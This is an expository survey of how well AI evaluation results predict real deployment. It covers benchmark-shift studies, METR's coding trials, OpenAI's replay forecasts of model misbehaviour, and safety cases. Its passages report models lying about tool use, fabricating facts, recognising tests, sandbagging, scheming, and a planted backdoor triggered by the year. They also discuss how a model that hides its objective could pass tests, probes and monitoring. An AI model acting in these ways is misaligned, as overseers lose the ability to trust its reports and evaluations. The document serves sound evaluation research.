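The theorems allow a system to pass every test and fail everywhere else. Researchers have tried to find out how often real systems come close to that by measuring the same systems in two settings and checking whether the results in one would have predicted the results in the other.

### The same models on new data

Some of the largest comparisons concern image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) scored more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on held-out images from the same source as their training data and again on images from a different source. When they plotted one score against the other, the models usually lay close to a straight line, even though bounds based on total variation allow the second score to fall almost anywhere if the two sets of images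 differ a lot. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for.

| Original images | Shifted images | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs, collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | New photographs, collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
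| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The line is straight only on a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0 and 100%. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}) + b.$$

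If $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$ (invented values), a model that scores 90% on the original images should score 78% on the shifted ones, and a model that scores 99% should score 97%. Both lose accuracy, but by a predictable amount. In experiments on CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

Finding $a$ and $b$ normally takes correct labels for the shifted images and the scores of several other models on them. The line therefore predicts how a new model will do in an environment where people have already tested others. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a partial way around this, based on how often two networks give the same answer, which we can count without knowing the right one. It finds that on data where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows almost the same line. Where the accuracy line fits badly, the agreement line does too,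 which gives the user some warning. But by Garg and colleagues' theorem, no method of this kind can work for every shift.

A close linear fit across thousands of models also doesn't help much in choosing between two models with nearly equal scores, such as two of the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

Accuracy on the original images poorly predicts accuracy on the shifted ones in Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images used to test tumour detection. The shifted images come from a hospital that contributed no training data, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models that classified about 95% of the original images correctly, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove this spread.

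On some datasets, models with higher accuracy on the original data have lower accuracy on the shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) gives several examples, including Camelyon17. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this inverse relation.

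A line fitted to overall accuracy can hide such reversals. Suppose model A scores higher than model B at the first hospital. At the second, A is 8 points more accurate than B on 40% of patients and 2 points less accurate on the other 60%. A is then 2 points better overall but worse for most patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups in which models with higher accuracy on the original data tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted data. They found some, occasionally containing more than half of the shifted data. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Searching for these groups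 requires knowing which cases the models got wrong, so a hospital can't do it before it has labels.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with a strong linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy leave out the harmful shifts that researchers built them to study. If that is right, the correlation depends partly on which test sets people have assembled.

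The evidence for language models is more mixed. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) further trained two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used at most 128 examples, then tested the models on seven other datasets for similar tasks. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% on the kind of data it had trained on, 86.0% on one of the other datasets, and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

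They also tested whether success on one shifted dataset predicts success on another. A model that does well on the original task tends to do well on all the shifted datasets, so at many points during training they measured how far each shifted score was above or below the score predicted from the original task. They then correlated these differences across datasets. The correlation was positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. The largest model had only 32 billion parameters and the tests covered only one kind of task, so these results may not hold for frontier systems.

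Frontier models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) that had scores on the same twelve benchmarks in July 2026. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one capability score predicts most benchmark results well, with exceptions such as models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. So someone who knows a model's scores on eleven benchmarks can probably make a decent guess about the twelfth.

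Much of this agreement reflects the passage of time, however. Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. Newer models are better at most things, which produces a high correlation even if two models from the same month differ in ways that are hard to predict. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as customer service in a bank. Zhu predicted these four slightly better from several factors than from one overall score, but the overall score did better under a different family of statistical methods. Zhu did not compare the benchmark scores with results at any actual employer.

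### Scores against programmers' work

Programming offers some more direct comparisons. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to score AI solutions to real problems from open-source software projects. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of such projects whether they would accept the solutions that passed. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions written by AI. METR concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing solutions, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The trade publication LeadDev puts the share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model. If the share is half, a model that scores 60% on the benchmark would produce acceptable solutions to about 30% of the problems.

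The solutions came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. METR does not claim that the gap is a basic limit on what those agents could do, because the agents, unlike a human programmer, had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments. The scores accurately measured performance on the automated tests, but assuming that code which passes those tests is ready to use would be the kind of unsupported step from one result to the next that Reynolds warned about.

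Even acceptable code may not save anyone time. To measure how AI tools affect working time, METR ran a trial between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR 2026). The developers' own forecast, in effect, was wrong even about the direction, since they thought AI was making them faster (Bowley 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

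METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

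Both of the later intervals include zero effect, and METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her a quarter of her working time, but if she submits only the tasks where it makes no difference, the trial will show no effect.

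Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimates a much larger benefit at Anthropic, where coding agents are estimated to have more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate is based on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The maintainers' verdicts on earlier agents are a reason to doubt that assumption, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

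These studies show that people can easily read too much into a benchmark score or, in the developers' case, into their own experience. None of the studies began with a rule for converting a score into a forecast of what would happen at work, so they don't show how accurate a careful forecast could be.

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made numerical forecasts and checked them. Their method, deployment simulation, replays real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model. They used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the last three models, using the previous model's conversations. Eleven are kinds of content that OpenAI doesn't allow or wants to limit, such as harassment or encouraging emotional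 dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as making up what a tool returned.

The same AI grader scored the simulated replies and the replies from real use, so each forecast predicts how often the grader will flag a behaviour. If the grader misses half of all cases before and after release, a forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate.

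Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. The first is to use OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Failing on more of them than the previous model did would suggest that a new model will misbehave more in use. The second is to assume that every rate of misbehaviour will stay the same as the previous model's.

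The simulation was good at predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Its comparison with the challenging prompts covers only disallowed content, because those prompts don't test other behaviours. Across the three changes of model, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without these three cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the prompts seven.

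Nobody could have identified these 13 cases before release, because they are the ones in which the rate later changed a lot. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. This narrower lead is closer to what a developer could have expected before release.

The forecasts of the rates themselves look accurate at first. Across the 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for three models), the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7.

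But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing changes. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
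|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. The simulation did correctly predict that lies about tools would triple. A forecast of unchanged rates would have missed that increase.

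Overall, the simulation was no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming unchanged rates. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule measures how improbable a forecast made the observed number of cases, so large misses on common behaviours weigh heavily. The simulation lost more on fabricated facts than it gained on lies about tools. Assuming unchanged rates was also hard to beat because many rates hardly moved between the two models. The simulation came closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine.

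Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors, including a mistyped rate that had favoured the simulation. The March forecasts did not beat either rival by a statistically significant margin. In the final analysis, the simulation's forecasts beat those from the challenging prompts by a margin that is just significant ($p = 0.047$), but the team says this should not count as confirmation, because it made the corrections after seeing the results.

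The simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of the simulated replies would have found it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knows of in this period. Because it is a single, fairly common behaviour and was found in retrospect, it isn't much evidence about what the audit would miss.

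### Changed traffic and an unfaithful copy

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by rerunning GPT-5.4 after its release, this time on conversations from its own deployment.

Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use. A simulation on the model's own conversations gives 10, and the original forecast, from the older model's conversations, was 15. The real rate and the first simulated rate come from the same traffic, so the factor of 4 between them is due to the environment. Both simulations use the same environment, so the change in traffic explains the factor of 1.5 between their results. In this example the two errors partly cancel, and the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.7.

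Differences between the test environment and deployment caused most of the largest forecast errors, including a 21-fold error for calculator hacking. If the test environment had matched deployment perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves users, and they say they have since fixed this.

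A change in traffic is an ordinary covariate shift, the kind of problem most of the theory addresses. The bigger errors arose because parts of the model's input that aren't in a recorded conversation, such as the current state of the tools, were missing or different in the simulation. A better bound on the shift in recorded conversations would not have reduced these errors.

The smaller error from traffic may be specific to this period, when each model replaced a fairly similar one within a few months. Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do. They also found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. More recent conversations might therefore give better forecasts, but OpenAI was adjusting its system prompt (the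 standing instructions a model receives) during these weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

The record also covers only misbehaviour that is common enough to measure. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, so good forecasts for harassment or invented facts are little evidence about rare and severe failures. The forecasts also apply only to the filtered ChatGPT traffic and don't cover other uses of the same model, such as running a company's accounts.

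### Test cues and simulated tools

Replaying real conversations makes a test much harder for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked it to sort them into real use and tests. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised the conventional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in solution.py.

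The researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while replying for signs of awareness of testing or oversight. Statements that it was in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about oversight of any kind appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of those tests. On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

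In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment, but an unreleased model has to continue conversations in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies. It might notice that the style isn't its own, and these figures don't measure whether it does.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their work depends on files, websites and other programs, which change constantly and which an unreleased agent could damage. The OpenAI team therefore used another model to simulate the tools. They worked with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's programming agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original records, and GPT-5.5, then unreleased, generated a new final turn for each.

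The model simulating the tools needed a lot of help. It received the original record, so that it could return the same result when the agent made the same request, and a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands. It could also look up past requests and responses from other sessions and had read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated version of the same final turn and was asked to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from a judge that can't tell them apart.

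When GPT-5.4 took over its own sessions in the simulation, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real records, which OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". This is evidence that the environment was faithful, but it isn't yet a successful forecast. The simulation predicted more misbehaviour for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories, but neither the paper nor the announcement compares those predictions with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. The sessions also came from OpenAI staff, whose requests may differ from other users'.

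### What outsiders can do with public data

All these results come from a developer that assessed its own models, with its own grader, on private conversations. To test whether outsiders could use the method, the team repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Across the three models whose behavior was forecast, predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

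*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. The predictions are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but too rough for most decisions about a particular rate. Simulating GPT-5.1 on these old conversations also produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

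Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader. The average forecast error for misaligned behaviour grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for replies in which a model conceals its uncertainty, presumably because the grader could no longer see what the model was unsure about.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers by having GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Anthropic's Petri, which targets serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal a general quality that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect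 ordinary faults, such as agreeing too readily. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is no evidence about high-stakes behaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, gave almost the same order, but it is also an OpenAI model.

WildChat was least useful for forecasting the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task or lying about a tool. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of longer conversations that involve tool use, which developers could check against their private data.

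## What must be added to test results to support a safety claim

OpenAI could check the forecasts it made from replayed conversations because the predicted faults were common enough to count. Nobody can check a claim such as "this model can't help anyone cause a catastrophe" that way, so a developer has to argue for it from test results and assumptions. Engineers in safety-critical industries set out such arguments in a *safety case*, and some AI developers have started to do the same.

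### The assumptions behind a clean test

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. Its evaluators list the ways in which the model could help. For each, they choose a simpler *proxy task*, such as finding a flaw in a practice network, and try to get the model to do it. The model fails every time. The claim follows if three other things are true:

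1. The list covers every way in which the model could help.
2. A model that can't do the proxy task can't do the real thing either.
3. If the model could do a proxy task, the evaluators would have got it to.

If the three assumptions hold, a model that could help with a break-in would do so in one of the listed ways. It could therefore do the matching proxy task, and the evaluators would have seen it succeed. If any of the assumptions is false, a dangerous model could have produced the same clean result.

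Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list these three assumptions for existing models. They propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one, and let outside experts review the justifications. They think developers may be able to justify all three when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators then only need to understand the threats as well as the attackers do. An AI system acting on its own might find a route no human thought of, do harm without the skills the proxy tasks measure, or underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to justify the assumptions for such systems.

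Doubts about the assumptions add up. If each of the three has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 15%. The argument then guarantees only 85% confidence in the claim, even if the test results are beyond doubt. To guarantee 99.9% confidence, the three chances must add up to no more than 0.1%.

Before training their next model, developers also want to know whether it will be dangerous. They usually look for *precursor* abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind such forecasts, including that the dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor and that the gap between them is wide enough to notice. Suppose a developer runs tests each time the computing power used in training grows fourfold. If the precursor appears at 1.5 times the computing power of the last tested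 model and the dangerous ability at 3 times, the developer will find both at once in the next test. Nobody has a method for predicting the size of this gap.

The proposal is stricter than its title suggests, because regulators could stop a developer from continuing if it failed to justify its assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart say that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so the rule would probably halt development of high-risk systems as soon as it took effect. Someone who rejects that consequence can still agree that developers should declare their assumptions, which resembles what Reynolds asks of people who extend benchmark results.

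### Lower and upper bounds on capability

A model's success at a task depends on the prompts, the tools and any extra training that people give it. Call each combination of these a method $m$, and let $s(m)$ be the model's success rate with it. Evaluators try the methods in some set $T$, while the danger depends on the set $A$ of methods that people can use after release. If attackers can use everything the evaluators tried, and perhaps more, then

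$$\max_{m \in T} s(m) \;\leq\; \max_{m \in A} s(m),$$

so the best test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do in the attackers' hands.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in a security test. When other researchers gave it better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

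The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a fixed system fails on a fixed distribution of cases. Giving the model better tools changes the system, so the bound doesn't cover the model with those tools.

The inequality reverses if the evaluators have tried every method the attackers can use. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could, in principle, assess misuse of an existing model this way, for example by retraining the model or testing a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. But they think current evaluations very probably miss important threats. For a system acting on its own, $A$ contains whatever the system can do, so it isn't enough for evaluators to outperform human attackers.

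A failed attempt is stronger evidence when more effort went into it. A quick test, like the first one of GPT-4 Turbo, is weak evidence. Months of failed attempts by a skilled team with full access are better evidence, but nobody has a principled way to tell when the attempts have come close to the model's limit.

### An inference that reviewers challenged

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To do that, according to the case, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic *situational awareness*, or working knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done poorly on proxy tasks for both, so DeepMind inferred that it lacked these abilities.

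In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this inference by asking how much more likely the model would be to fail the tests if it lacked the ability than if it had it. There were eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine followed the same pattern, in which the model could complete its task only if it realised it had to change a configuration file.

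An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as a model with it, and that we start with even odds. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds by $2^{11} = 2{,}048$, making us 99.95% confident that the model lacks the ability. If the nine similar tests count as one, only three independent failures remain, which multiply the odds by 8 and make us 89% confident.

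The model might also have failed because it lacked persistence or skill with tools. Most of the tests covered a single session, but in real use the model might gain awareness gradually from stored memories. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results are moderate evidence that the model doesn't reliably show the specific behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the situational awareness that matters in deployment.

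DeepMind had already acknowledged that the tasks might be too hard or too specific, and that the model might have underperformed. On this point, the reviewers went further mainly by showing how narrow the tests were. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one.

### The dispute over what laws require

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), of the company Lexsi Labs, make a more general objection in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. Their examples of laws that demand safety claims include the EU's AI Act and SB-53, a 2025 California law.

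Seth and Sankarapu say that Article 14 of the AI Act requires human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output but doesn't specify how accurate the interpretation must be or how anyone should check it. They think a developer could satisfy a permissive reading of the article by providing a map of the parts of the input that most influenced the answer, without showing that the overseer had understood the system.

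They describe SB-53 as requiring developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks and to disclose critical incidents within 15 days. They argue that such a report is meaningful only if the developer can show, for instance, that its model has no early signs of escaping human control. Outsiders can't verify that from test results and documents.

Neither example quite supports the word "demands" in Seth and Sankarapu's title. Interpreting an output correctly is a much weaker requirement than proving that a model has no hidden objective. They themselves call the absence of hidden objectives an implicit assumption of SB-53, and they accept that a developer can comply without anyone verifying it. Their argument works better as a warning to regulators who might read a compliant report as proof of safety.

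They also concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow properties with moderate consequences, such as demographic bias or robustness to specified changes in the input. Their best example is AI Verify, a toolkit from Singapore that measures such properties with tests that outsiders can repeat. This fits the sampling theory, since an evaluator can estimate a bias rate on a stated set of cases by counting.

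### What internal evidence adds

Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to check three kinds of white-box evidence alongside the usual tests. The first is a probe of the model's internal activations. The second is *activation patching*, in which researchers replace some activations with those from another input and see whether the behaviour changes. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

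White-box evidence is attractive because of results like Srivastava's lower bound, which applies to evaluators who see only outputs. Suppose a probe looks for a dangerous internal state. It detects a share $a$ of the cases where the state is present and correctly clears a share $b$ of the others. If the state occurs in a share $d$ of deployment cases, the probe flags a share

$$q = a\,d + (1-b)(1-d) = (1-b) + g\,d, \qquad g = a+b-1.$$

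An evaluator who knows $a$ and $b$ can therefore estimate $d$ as $(q-(1-b))/g$. For example, if the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case and flags 18% of them, the state occurs in $(0.18-0.10)/0.8 = 10\%$. Any sampling error in $q$ gets divided by $g$, so by Hoeffding's inequality, estimating $d$ to within $t$ with a failure chance of at most $\eta$ takes

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2g^2t^2}$$

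random deployment cases. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, a perfect probe needs about 18,400 cases and the 90% probe about 28,800. A probe that is right only 60% of the time needs about 461,000.

Srivastava claims a similar result for the expected loss in deployment, but his correction for the probe's mistakes is wrong. He says $\frac{18}{g^2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$ cases from the test and as many from deployment are enough to estimate the loss to within $\varepsilon$. With the 90% probe and the same margin and confidence, that is about 1.5 million of each. But if the state occurs in 10% of cases in both the test and deployment, and the system fails exactly when the state is present, his method gives a failure rate of about 1.2%, however many cases it uses. The true rate is 10%.

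The sound formula still assumes the probe is as accurate in deployment as it was when researchers measured it. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If the false-alarm rate rose to 2% in deployment, an evaluator who didn't know this would estimate that about 1% of answers were deceptive even if none were. If the model deceived people in a way the probe couldn't detect, she would estimate zero, and more data wouldn't correct either error.

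In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training didn't remove this behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of white-box methods, reports that later probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. But researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour, whereas an evaluator searching for an unknown objective has no known examples of it to work from.

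Barez and colleagues say white-box methods are most needed for tasks such as verifying that a capability is absent. They warn that an analysis may find one internal pathway to a behaviour and miss the others, which makes absence especially hard to establish. They call the assumption that understanding a model's workings makes the model safer "largely untested".

### Restricting and watching a system's use

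Narrowing a safety claim also makes it easier to support. Barrett and colleagues complained that DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They suggested limiting such a claim to a specific environment with specific oversight, so that it no longer applies if the oversight is missing.

Restrictions can also tighten the bounds for distribution shift. In an earlier example, a system failed on 0.1% of test cases, but 10% of deployment requests were of a kind the test didn't include, so its failure rate could be as high as 10.1%. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the untested kind and lets everything else through. Untested requests are then about 0.1% of what reaches the system, and the failure rate is at most about 0.2%. The developer must also assume that the filter will keep working when people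 try to get around it. If a thief copies the model's parameters, neither the filter nor any other limit on access will help.

In a *staged release*, the developer starts with a small group of users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This provides cases from real use but exposes those users to any failures. If no failures are recorded, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. That bound holds only if someone would have noticed a failure, and only for later users who resemble the first group. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a powerful misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use, before any release.

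Monitoring can reveal failures that the tests missed, but only if people can recognise them and act before the damage is irreversible. Barez and colleagues also mention that test results become outdated when a developer updates the model after release, and monitoring helps with this too.

### Whether the assumption only moves

Srivastava argues that testing outputs can't give worst-case guarantees on its own, so developers should combine it with white-box methods, limits built into the system, and monitoring. His theorems support the claim about output testing, but they don't show that the combination is enough.

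Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that white-box evidence would only replace one weak form of assurance with another that looks more scientific. They reply that three kinds of evidence that agree are more convincing than any one alone.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose testing, probing and monitoring would each miss 10% of dangerous systems. Together they would miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent, but still 10% if they all missed the same systems. A system that hides its objective and waits for a rare opportunity might pass the tests, the early stages of a release and months of monitoring for the same reason.

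The supplements replace one assumption with another, but people can sometimes check the new one. A developer can attack its own filter and count what gets through, and it can compare early users with later ones. But it has no comparable way to check whether a probe would recognise an objective that nobody has thought of. Seth and Sankarapu accept that white-box evidence may not be reproducible enough, in which case they say governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.
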